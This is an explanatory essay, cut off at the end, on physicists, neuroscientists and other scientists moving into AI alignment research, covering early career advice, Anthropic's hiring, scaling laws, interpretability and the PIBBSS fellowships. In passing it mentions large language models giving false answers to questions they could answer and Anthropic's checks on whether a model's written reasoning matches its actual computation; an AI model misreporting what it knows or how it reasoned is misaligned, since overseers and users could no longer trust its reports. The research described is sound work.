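# Moving from physics, neuroscience and other sciences into AI alignment research

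## The first advice on changing fields, 2016 to 2018

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. The field began very small. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *AI safety technical research* that even in 2022 only about 300 people worked on technical ways of reducing existential risks from AI. Since about 2016, people in AI safety have tried to enlarge the field by recruiting from physics, neuroscience, biology and the social sciences.

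Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, whatever the effect on safety. Both alignment and capabilities research use machine learning (ML), which trains a program on data instead of writing out its behaviour by hand. Both mostly use neural networks, programs built from many simple numerical units whose connections change during training. Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at the AI company OpenAI, described a typical alignment project in Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *PhD or programming?* (2018). Researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward, but a formula that rewards good backflips is hard to write. So they showed people two clips of the robot at a time and asked which was better. The system learned what to aim for from a few hundred answers.

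That is alignment research because its purpose was to teach the machine what a person wanted. Finding a way to train the same robot in half the time would be capabilities research. Plenty of work falls between the two. For example, alignment teams developed learning from human feedback, and companies then adopted it very widely, as the OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo noted in *AGI safety career advice* (2023).

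Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks, and those working on "mechanistic" interpretability try to recover the algorithms the networks have learned. Ngo compares this work to a change in psychology. Most ML researchers, like the behaviourists, look only at inputs and outputs, while interpretability researchers look at the processing in between.

AI companies loosely divide the labour between research scientists, who choose questions and lead projects, and research engineers, who build and run the experiments and often have no doctorate in the field. Ziegler guessed that about 75% of an ML researcher's work is the same as an ML engineer's, consisting of writing models, running them and fixing bugs. His fellow guest Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, thought job titles were a poor guide and instead sorted the work by skill into ordinary software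 engineering, implementing ML algorithms, choosing research directions, and theory.

Almost all the early advice to scientists changing fields was about getting a job in AI. A scientist may find one quickly, but the move may or may not help alignment research.

### A physicist's view of recruiting physicists

On 24 May 2016 Jared Kaplan, an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, spoke with Holden Karnofsky, executive director of the grant-making organisation the Open Philanthropy Project. They discussed how to interest physicists in AI research, especially research on the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's published notes, *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), summarise his impressions of how physicists think about their careers. Kaplan later moved into AI himself and worked on scaling laws, the empirical formulas for how a model's prediction error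 falls as its size, data or computing power grows.

Kaplan thought the people most open to a change were also the hardest to judge. Undergraduates and new graduate students are more idealistic and less committed, but they have little work to show, and junior physicists have good reason to hide that they are thinking of leaving. Late-stage doctoral students and postdocs have a record that recruiters can assess, but they are less likely to be looking to leave.

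Those who do leave usually want better pay than a postdoc offers, more practical work, or a clearer benefit to the world. AI companies could compete on pay. Kaplan expected it to be harder to convince physicists of the benefit to the world, because by default they did not think research on AI risk was important. Most did not know the field well enough to weigh its arguments at a technical level, and they might not think it worth their time to learn. They had also seen subfields promoted based on results that turned out to be wrong, so a research agenda, many papers and a few credible supporters would not impress them much. They might also ask why anyone was recruiting physicists when computer scientists were available.

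The main remedy the two discussed was a two-day conference. In one version, a couple of dozen junior physicists and five to ten senior ones would hear the case together. In the other, the organisers would first meet with senior physicists only, persuade some of them, and have those people speak at a second meeting for juniors. Kaplan did not expect the senior physicists to change fields, but thought they could lend credibility and pass the word to students who were already restless. He warned that conferences to recruit people from one field into another were very uncommon, so this one might look odd, and that it might draw too few people or fail to convince them. Afterwards the organisers could offer fellowships in academic ML, job interviews, introductions, and scholarships for people who needed time to study.

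He was doubtful about ordinary grants, since scientists tend to apply for money to continue what they were already doing. He thought tens or hundreds of millions of dollars might persuade them to change fields. His model was Jim Simons, the founder of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who was offering groups of professors $2.5 million a year for four to seven years to create or revive a subfield. The groups could hire postdocs and run summer schools, which would give younger people the impression that the subfield had a future. A cheaper idea was a prestigious summer programme for undergraduates in computer science, and possibly mathematics or physics, with a clear path to ML jobs.

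Kaplan offered no figures on how many physicists leave or where they go, so this is the judgement of one well-placed person. Much of the proposed help led to machine learning in general. A physicist could have taken the scholarship, the interview and the job and ended up in capabilities research. Large grants for a named subfield were the main exception, because they would have paid for a particular kind of research.

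### Two people who moved

By November 2018, when 80,000 Hours released the interview with Olsson and Ziegler, the audience had changed. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was addressing people, many of them software engineers, who already took AI risk seriously and wanted to know how to enter the field, so persuasion, Kaplan's hardest problem, hardly came up.

Olsson double-majored in computer science and in brain and cognitive science at MIT, then began a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. She left after three years with a master's degree, and would have left after two if the university had been more generous with leave. For a long time she was unhappy without knowing why, since her lab and project were both good. She later attributed this to the solitary work, the slow results, and having arrived with interests but no specific question she was trying to answer.

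In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial task, building a programming interface for one of its tools in her afternoons and evenings, and then hired her as a software engineer. The reasons she gave were similar to Kaplan's and included prestige, high pay, and friends who worried about AI's long-term effects.

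At OpenAI she worked on Universe, a project to turn any computer game into a training environment for reinforcement learning, and then on a system for measuring the progress of agents that played the video game Dota 2. Both projects were closer to capabilities research than to alignment. She then joined a Google Brain team studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. She considered that work relevant to safety. But in 2018, two years after leaving neuroscience, she said her technical output had not yet had much impact, although her career in AI was going very well.

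Neuroscience gave her modest but useful experience in fitting statistical models to data, and the statistical maturity that came with it. Her job at Google required TensorFlow, a software library she did not know well enough when she started, and she learned it there. *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide, similarly encourages others, saying that computational neuroscientists may not need to go back to study.

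Ziegler moved faster. He studied computer science at MIT, where he worked on formal verification and helped prove that a file system would never lose data. He then started a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford with almost no experience in the field. He took leave after two weeks, partly because he had so much to catch up on and partly because he had no research plan of his own that he believed in. After some months off, he asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers in deep reinforcement learning that Josh Achiam, another member of the team, had compiled.

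Olsson and 80,000 Hours staff describe what followed in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the written companion to the interview. Over six weeks, Ziegler and a housemate read 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. They spent most of the remaining time on code, and in some weeks they worked twelve hours a day.

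They rebuilt a handful of algorithms from two families. Q-learning methods train a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. Policy-gradient methods adjust the choice of actions directly, making those that turned out well more likely. For each algorithm, the pair started with an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and then moved on to Atari games. Each algorithm took two to ten days. They could not get their version of one, called PPO, to match the scores of OpenAI's public version until they compared the two programs closely. They found that small choices in how to prepare the game's images mattered more than their bugs. They lost another week because a TensorFlow function was failing to pass the training signal back through one of its inputs. They tracked down the fault by turning one setting up to its maximum and seeing no effect.

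Ziegler got offers from OpenAI and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. He joined OpenAI's safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer. His case is more directly relevant to alignment than Olsson's. Four months into the job, he estimated that without him the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least half a year. He also believed that his work gave the team's scientists, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, more time to think about their alignment schemes.

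Neither story shows that a scientist who cannot program could do the same. Both people had computer science degrees. Ziegler had also been admitted to a top ML doctoral program, was in direct contact with the man who ran the team, and could afford months without pay. He said that his knowledge was shaky at the end of the six weeks, that few people had tried this route, and that he expected it to take others longer. Olsson attributed much of her success to luck, because OpenAI happened to be hiring in the year she quit. Her guess that most software developers could make a similar move does not cover scientists who cannot program.

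### The advice, and what became of it

Olsson advised listeners to start by picking a specific problem. She saw "AI safety" as a community rather than a single field, whose members did work that had little in common. Some trained systems on human feedback, others proved theorems about decision-making, and her own team tested how easily classifiers break. Someone who wants to "work on AI safety" therefore cannot know what to learn. She told listeners to write down a concrete plan for getting to work on their chosen problem and send it to someone already doing that work, who would probably strike out half of the reading.

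The person then takes the smallest step that brings them closer. A software engineer might take a statistics class, ask a manager for a day a week to work on machine learning, or take an ordinary programming job at a company that does ML. Learning goals should be testable. Getting a particular algorithm to play a particular Atari game is a better goal than "learn reinforcement learning", which has no end point.

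In its written guide, 80,000 Hours told readers to choose a subfield, read a few dozen of its main papers, rebuild a few basic algorithms, and allow at least 200 hours. The two guests differed a little on reproducing papers. Ziegler favoured starting straight away. Olsson, who had never implemented PPO, thought papers often leave out the tricks that make a method work, and she got more from reading published code line by line. She suggested a practical online course for beginners who would get stuck.

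The guide's entry requirements were stricter than its tone suggested. For research engineering, they included a technical degree or comparable experience, and enough programming skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. Many physicists would have had the degree but not the programming skill. Even good programmers sometimes disliked the work. Ziegler knew of a couple of them who had tried out for OpenAI's safety team and decided that machine learning was too much of a pain.

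Olsson made one argument that applies to scientists because of their research training. Some safety problems had settled questions and methods, so an engineer could start on them at once, but others had neither and needed people who could work out how to approach them. She thought a doctorate in an unrelated technical subject could be good preparation for the second kind, because it teaches research judgement in a field where it is clearer how to proceed. Her example was a doctorate in theoretical computer science, like Christiano's, which left open how far the argument extends to physics or biology.

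Much of this advice has lasted. 80,000 Hours still recommends replicating papers, but now adds that anyone planning to spend over 100 hours on it should get feedback on the choice first. It also quotes a rough hiring test from Google DeepMind, which is whether the applicant can reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* keeps the principle of learning by doing the real work. *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice* (2026) recommends a version of Olsson's plan-checking, in which readers ask the organisation what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. Ngo wrote that physicists and mathematicians tend to overestimate how much theory they need, when first-year university mathematics is enough to begin and coding matters much more.

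Other parts of the early advice have changed. In a 2022 note on Olsson's guide, 80,000 Hours told readers that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. PyTorch has replaced TensorFlow as the library to learn, and language models have joined reinforcement learning as a subject to study. 80,000 Hours also warns that a job taken to gain experience may advance AI capabilities and do harm. It treats a doctorate as close to the default for people who want to lead research, so it is less enthusiastic about skipping one than the 2018 advice was.

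The optimism about speed has held up least well. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, a safety researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called the move realistic for most software engineers who attempted it but thought the standard was high. 80,000 Hours has since seen people move over from other quantitative fields in less than a year, but describes them as exceptionally talented. Olsson had expected employers to let quick learners pick up what they lacked while working. But in late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found organisations so short of senior staff that they preferred people who needed almost no supervision. It also found that AI systems that now do much of the engineering were further raising the standard for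 juniors.

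## Physicists and neuroscientists at Anthropic, 2018 to 2026

Jared Kaplan began to move into AI two years after telling Open Philanthropy how hard it would be to recruit physicists. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) told young startup founders that he had worked on particle physics, cosmology and string theory, and had become frustrated and a little bored because physics was moving too slowly. Friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important, but for a while he did not believe them.

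He began working on machine learning part-time in early 2018, according to Zhou Xiangyue (2026) in *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的*, a Chinese news feature on physicists in AI. In early 2021 he and six others founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He is now its chief science officer.

In 2019 he wrote a set of lecture notes, *Notes on Contemporary Machine Learning for Physicists*. He presents machine learning as curve fitting with very many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The mathematics is mostly probability, statistics, information theory and optimisation, at about advanced undergraduate level. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) lists the notes among the readings for a physics course. The notes support Ngo's view that physicists already know enough mathematics to start, but they teach machine learning in general and would be equally useful to a future capabilities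 researcher.

Kaplan says physics helped him less through its techniques than through the habit of looking for the largest trend in a subject and trying to make it precise. When AI researchers told him that learning converges exponentially, he asked whether it might instead follow a power law. He calls such questions dumb and thinks many are still unanswered. Approximations for very large matrices, long familiar in physics, have been somewhat useful to him, but he did not apply quantum field theory to AI. He thinks neuroscience and biology are the sciences closest to interpretability.

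Kaplan went further in *Human Level AI by 2030?*, a talk he gave to physicists at CERN in June 2024. He said that established AI researchers think like engineers or like people who prove theorems, and that this puts them at a disadvantage to physicists who are new to the field. He based this on his own experience, in a part of the talk meant to persuade the audience that they could contribute.

### The scaling law of 2020

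The trend that Kaplan made precise concerns a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), he, Sam McCandlish, Dario Amodei and others trained language models of many sizes. They found that, as long as data and computing power were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

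Here N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements and α is about 0.076. Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, which is a 16% reduction. Halving the loss requires about 9,000 times as many parameters.

This is why Kaplan's question about exponentials mattered. If the loss fell exponentially with size, each additional billion parameters would remove the same share of it, and a moderately large model would get almost all the benefit. With a power law, each such reduction requires multiplying the size again, so progress continues but becomes very expensive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the people at OpenAI who recognised this early went on to found Anthropic.

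One piece of practical advice in the 2020 paper was wrong. For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and his co-authors recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by about the square root of the increase in computing power, or roughly 3.2 times here. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, because they used the same computing power to train it on about four times as much text. Losses still fell predictably, but developers had been building models that were too large for their data. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI* (2023), an interview on an investor's website, Amodei described the square-root rule as the basic logic of the scaling laws.

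All of this was capabilities research, and it let AI companies estimate the cost of a better model. Kaplan calls a steeper slope the holy grail of the subject, because a developer that found one would gain a growing advantage over its rivals as it added computing power.

Even so, Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders and the head of its interpretability research, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021) that the work helped alignment. He hoped to find scaling laws for safety, which might relate a model's size and the amount of human feedback it gets to whether it does what people want. Researchers could then study the safety of models that nobody had built yet. But he pointed out that a smooth fall in the loss can hide sudden jumps in particular abilities, such as arithmetic.

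His main argument was that safety researchers need access to the largest models because some problems appear only in them. For example, the largest language models of the time gave false answers to questions that they demonstrably could answer, while smaller ones struggled to say anything coherent. Olah estimated that researchers who waited for other people's models would be one to three years behind. If he was right, physicists who are good at scaling help alignment indirectly, by building the models that others need to study. He also accepted that every larger model encourages competitors a little, so the benefit depends on Anthropic's safety work outweighing that effect.

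### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

Olah has no university degree and says he knows little about neuroscience. In his short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he listed six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's.

Three of Olah's advantages over neuroscientists concern what he can measure. A neuroscientist gets noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every neuron in a network for millions of images, and the neurons will be unchanged when he returns to them later. He also has all the connections and their strengths, whereas even a complete map of a brain's wiring would leave the strengths unknown. Finally, he has fewer neurons to understand, because image networks reuse the same detectors at every position in a picture. The early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct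 neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

Olah has two more advantages in finding causes. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting a whole head, an ear, or something that just tends to appear near dogs. To find out which, Olah uses feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the neuron fire more. Everything in the final image is there because it increased the firing. Researchers can also switch neurons off, force them to chosen values or rewrite single connections. Olah cites work from 2020 in which Hilton and colleagues made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

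The sixth advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Two laboratories cannot share one living brain for long, but Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars. He adds as a bonus that nobody has to experiment on animals.

Neuroscientists who move into AI need programming in place of much of their hard-won laboratory skill. Amodei, for example, studied physics as an undergraduate and nerve cells in the retina for his doctorate, and Zhou describes him working in a clean room to build an electrode array that could record from many cells at once. The equivalent recording in an artificial network takes a few lines of code. Neuroscientists can still use their experimental reasoning, such as choosing informative stimuli, distrusting correlations, and testing a claim about a neuron by removing it.

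Knowledge of the brain can also suggest what to look for in a model. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Olah's team at OpenAI found a neuron that fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. Neuroscientists had already found cells in people that respond in this way to the actress Halle Berry. But being able to inspect every neuron in a model is not enough to understand it. Researchers also study circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together carry out an algorithm. In 2021 the largest circuit that the researchers had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

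Olah gave career advice in a second interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. The advice was for anyone entering machine learning, but parts of it suit scientists well. He recommends finding a useful combination of skills instead of competing to be the best at one. His own early contributions came from knowing a fair amount about machine learning and drawing fairly well. He also cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who could solve integrals his colleagues couldn't because he had learned different methods. On this view, a neuroscientist should keep using neuroscience, provided that AI researchers need what it produces.

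He divides research ability into taste, which is choosing good problems, and technique. Testing one's taste by finishing whole projects is slow, so he suggests listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. For technique, he recommends programming side by side with someone skilled. He favours finding such people through unsolicited emails, though he says 99% of those he gets are terrible. He has spent a week on a single email, reading five of the recipient's papers before writing only a few paragraphs. He also suggests approaching somebody a little less famous. To choose between a doctorate and a company, he suggests comparing the specific research groups.

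### Five features in two dimensions

In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so studying one neuron at a time works poorly. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations, the values its neurons take. Anthropic attributes the neurons' unrelated responses to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw.

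Suppose a network has to store five features in two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, with the directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon seen from its centre. To read a feature back, it measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If only feature A is present, with strength 1, then A reads 1. The other four should read 0, but the two neighbours read cos 72° = 0.31 and the two on the far side read cos 144° = −0.81.

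The network removes these errors with a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so both readings of −0.81 become zero. To remove the 0.31s, the network can subtract a constant from every reading before applying the ReLU, and make the directions about 20% longer so that A still reads 1. The network then recovers any feature exactly if it is fully present and no other feature is present.

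The network can misread an input that contains two features at once. Call the corners A to E in order, and suppose A and C are both present. Each pushes the other's reading below zero, so both are read as zero, while B, which is absent, reads 0.45. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each one appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about one input in a thousand, but if each appears in half of inputs, they coincide in four out of five. When features are this dense, the network does better to store two at right angles and drop the other three, and Elhage and colleagues found that networks trained on dense features did that.

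"Toy Models of Superposition" borrows several ideas from physics to describe its results. As the sparsity and importance of a feature varied, the network switched abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension and putting it in superposition. The paper plots these regimes in a phase diagram, like the ones physicists draw for ice, water and steam. It also compares the patterns of directions to the Thomson problem, which is to work out how electrons repelling one another arrange themselves on a sphere.

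Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who all trained in physics, co-wrote the paper, as did Catherine Olsson, the former neuroscience student. Elhage came from software engineering. It is hard to know which of them supplied the physics, and someone without a physics degree could have used it. But unlike the scaling law, the paper was about understanding what models do, which Anthropic pursues to make them safe.

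It also led to a practical method, in which researchers train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set, hoping that each direction will represent one feature. The underlying idea, sparse coding, has roots in neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1996 to model cells in the visual cortex. Anthropic says in *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, that it has found millions of features in one of its commercial models. It says it has also traced how another of these models plans ahead and reasons in several steps, and examined whether the model's written reasoning is faithful to its actual computation. It calls these results a stepping stone towards its goal of understanding networks mechanistically.

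According to *Field Guide*, a personal website on the subject, *MIT Technology Review* named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies for 2026, and Google DeepMind's team has turned from pursuing full understanding to solving safety problems directly with imperfect but useful understanding. The work can also help capabilities, and Amodei said in 2023 that findings about how models work often suggest ways to make them better or more efficient.

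### Whom Anthropic hired

Zhou reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said two-thirds of the company's first 15 or so employees had physics doctorates. Anthropic had what it called a "Physicist Pipeline" for recruiting people who were good at quantitative analysis and teaching them machine learning. But it found other people harder to recruit. In 2021, when Anthropic had 17 staff, Olah told 80,000 Hours that its priorities were two kinds of engineer and a security specialist. Researchers were running the company's computing cluster themselves, and he thought a specialist would free more than an hour of their time for every hour worked.

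Dario Amodei told Midha why Anthropic favored hiring physicists. He said newcomers to a field like biology need years to absorb what others already know, but AI is young and changes so quickly that talented generalists can often outperform people with long experience, whose knowledge may even hold them back. Anthropic's founders knew many physicists, so they hired from that group. He said the company had statistics showing this worked, but he gave none, and he did not say whether the hires did well at alignment or at machine learning generally.

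In August 2023 Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people with physics doctorates learn machine learning and contribute very quickly "in most cases", and that Anthropic might have 30 or 40 physicists. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) that the company had about 300 employees at the start of 2024. Physicists therefore probably made up at least a tenth of the staff, a large share for an AI company but far below the two-thirds of its early days.

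Olah described a similar mixture in July 2023, in a Twitter thread advertising jobs on his team. Most members had previously worked in other fields, including physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. He added that three of Anthropic's seven founders had doctorates in physics. One team member replied that he had switched from astronomy about a year earlier. Olah told readers not to let a lack of experience in the area put them off.

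Anthropic makes the same offer more generally on its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*. As of July 2025, the company said there that many of its technical staff had arrived with no machine-learning experience, and that about half had some. About half have a doctorate, and several never went to college. However, some roles do require machine-learning experience, and candidates in programming interviews must write, run and debug code while the interviewer watches.

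For the interpretability team, "no experience needed" is misleading. In the same thread, Olah asked for deep scientific or engineering experience and "some nontrivial engagement" with the problems of mechanistic interpretability, such as replicating published results or running one's own experiments. The advertisement he linked to, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, listed three requirements: a strong research record in any field, some work on interpretability, and familiarity with Python. Anthropic kept all three in the 2026 version, which offers $315,000 to $560,000 a year. So an astronomer does not need to have held a job in AI, but does need to have started doing interpretability research, usually unpaid and alongside other work. This is close to what Olsson and Ziegler advised in 2018.

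Anthropic's careers page doesn't list the share of staff who are physicists, and Amodei's figure dates from 2023. In late 2024, when the company had nearly 1,000 employees, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it was still hiring many theoretical physicists, but also many senior people, including some from other AI companies. He still argued that experience can be a disadvantage, because newcomers are more willing to look at familiar data in new ways. He recommended interpretability to young people partly because he thought only about 100 people were working on it.

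The case that physicists can get AI jobs quickly is therefore fairly good, at least for the ones Anthropic chose. It is much less clear whether alignment research benefits. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing people into AI who might later leave and start their own projects. Amodei accepted this as a side effect of building frontier models. He thought many of the physicists would have entered AI anyway, as an earlier generation had gone into finance, but that some would not have.

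Zhou describes Yao Shunyu, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Stanford and felt that his research had had almost no effect on the world. In 2024 Yao left a postdoctoral position at Berkeley after two weeks to work on Claude at Anthropic. In September 2025 he moved to Google DeepMind, where he continues to develop large models.

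## PIBBSS and methods from biology, physics and the social sciences, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic hired physicists mainly for their general ability and taught them machine learning. The founders of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) also wanted to use what scientists know about their own subjects. Since 2022 PIBBSS has run fellowships that pair scholars from other disciplines with alignment researchers.

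### The argument and the main objection

The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, describes this difficulty in *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, and wants a systematic way around it. Brains, ant colonies and legal systems already exist, and scientists have long studied them.

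The argument for using that knowledge has three premises. The first is that natural and artificial systems share some principles of intelligent behaviour. Both adapt, pursue goals and keep working when conditions change. Alignment researchers had already relied on this premise to argue that training an AI system towards one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Their example was natural selection, which favoured genes that spread but produced people who want many other things.

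The second premise is that other disciplines already understand some of these principles. Biologists, for instance, have two explanations for why organisms survive so many mutations. Robust designs may be so common that a random search usually finds one, or selection may specifically favour them. Knowing which is right could help researchers judge whether ordinary training will make an AI system's good behaviour robust or they must train for robustness deliberately.

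The third premise is that people can apply this knowledge to alignment research. To do so, they need to know both subjects well and check where the comparison between them fails. Few alignment researchers have time to learn neuroscience properly, and neuroscientists rarely have a professional reason to learn about alignment. The fellowship was meant to bring the two groups together.

The main objection is that AI systems may differ from organisms and societies in the ways that matter. Hossaini argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that living things draw energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, whereas current AI systems only pursue goals that someone has assigned to them. If animals avoid damage because they have to keep themselves alive, a biologist's account of that behaviour may not apply to a language model. Hossaini does not reject biology, though, and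 thinks the more likely danger is that digital systems will acquire the kind of agency that organisms have.

Ammann responds by distrusting every analogy but placing more confidence in a conclusion that several of them support. This works only if the analogies have different flaws. Brains, ant colonies and markets all consist of living things, so the difference Hossaini describes could undermine all three. The organisers also let alignment researchers propose most of the projects, so that someone who understood AI would notice a shallow comparison. Even so, one fellow wrote in a survey quoted in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 programme that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. Artificial networks are easier to measure than brains, as Olah said, but they may still work differently.

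### The first fellowship

For the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS received 121 applications, interviewed about 40 people and accepted 20. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics. The other two were a chemist and a computational social scientist. Only four had any technical knowledge of AI risk, and six had barely come across the subject.

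The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They then worked for 12 weeks on research projects, with 14 mentors from alignment research and a stipend of $3,000 a month. They also attended two retreats, one near Oxford and one near Prague.

The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship made a significant difference to 12 fellows, compared with what they would have done otherwise. Of the 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, and 6 of those said it was better.

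The organisers reported several problems. Fellows shared too little written work, partly because academics have reason to save their results for a formal paper. Some had other professional commitments that limited their time or influenced their choice of topic. The organisers also taught too little machine learning and attracted few people from law, political theory and the more theoretical parts of economics and sociology.

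The third premise also held up worst in the projects where it would have been most useful. About half of the projects dealt with general theories of agency, minds or complex systems. Fellows and mentors in these areas already shared much of their vocabulary, and about half of these projects gained momentum, but the organisers accept that such work mostly helps alignment indirectly. Projects on the foundations of aligning present-day machine-learning systems were closer to practical use, but their mentors were less enthusiastic about the results, and the fellows who did well tended to know machine learning already. An evolutionary biologist, for example, may understand selection well but not know what corresponds to it in a neural network.

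These are the organisers' own judgements, made without a comparison group. The results do show that PIBBSS could attract scholars from many fields, and that most of the mentors who replied were glad to have taken part. The failures the organisers admitted are fairly credible, since they had little reason to invent them. The figure of 12 is much weaker because it rests largely on how little many of those fellows knew about AI risk beforehand. Someone who applies for a fellowship on AI risk is already interested and might have found another way into the field. The organisers could have followed up the roughly 20 people they interviewed who did not join, though even that comparison would have been imperfect, because they presumably chose the candidates they thought most likely to succeed.

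### Later cohorts and a new name

In 2023 PIBBSS took 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows had on average about three years' more research experience than the first cohort, and most were finishing a doctorate or had recently finished one. To get more written work from the fellows, the organisers required three reports and ended the programme with a public symposium. They also brought everyone to Prague for the last six weeks. The organisers were happier than in 2022 with the research and with the number of fellows who kept working on AI risk, but they still had more success with neuroscience, evolutionary theory and the study of dynamical systems than with the social sciences.

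In 2024 the programme moved to a shared AI safety office in London and had 12 fellows. PIBBSS reported that six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. One fellow, Matthew Clarke, came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. He found that the features do not occur independently, and that some pairs appear together far more often than others. Simple models of superposition often assume independence, as the earlier five-feature example did. His project improved understanding of a tool that alignment researchers already use, although he seems to have contributed a scientist's care with data more than any idea from biology.

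From January 2024, PIBBSS also supported full-time research affiliates who already had their own research direction. It added a track on cooperation between AI systems to its 2025 fellowship. Its funding also grew. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for the fellowship in March 2023, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants totalling $1,686,290 in April 2025.

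The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and kept the old name for the fellowship. Some of its newer programmes are more mathematical. It and the Fields Institute in Toronto advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematics of interpretability, with topics including mean field theory and renormalisation, which physicists use to describe systems with very many interacting parts. The fellowship remains open to ecologists, linguists and political theorists. The organisation ran the fellowship in London again in summer 2026 and announced a first winter cohort of about 20 in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

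Principles of Intelligence counts 73 alumni "placed" in government, AI safety labs and universities. The first three cohorts had 50 fellows in total, so this is probably close to everyone who had finished by then. Many fellows were already academics, and a university post may simply continue their careers, so the 73 did not necessarily all change fields. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to alignment and is now a researcher at Anthropic. Agustín Martinez Suñé finished a doctorate in computer science and took a postdoctoral post at Oxford. Daniel Herrmann, a fellow in 2022, is an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina and says the fellowship still influences how he thinks about his work. All three credit the programme, but the organisation chose which testimonials to publish.

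### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers brought a complete method with them into AI alignment research. According to MATS, Shai spent more than a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford, and Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics and worked for five years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They co-founded Simplex, a research organisation that studies how AI systems represent information.

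Their first paper on the subject was *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). It lists PIBBSS as one of Shai's two affiliations and as the only affiliation of co-author Lucas Teixeira. PIBBSS cited the paper as one of its outputs in a funding appeal on Manifund, *PIBBSS affiliate program funding*. Riechers did not list PIBBSS as an affiliation, but he worked on a follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), whose authors thank PIBBSS for financial support.

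The method comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Researchers in the field ask what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible.

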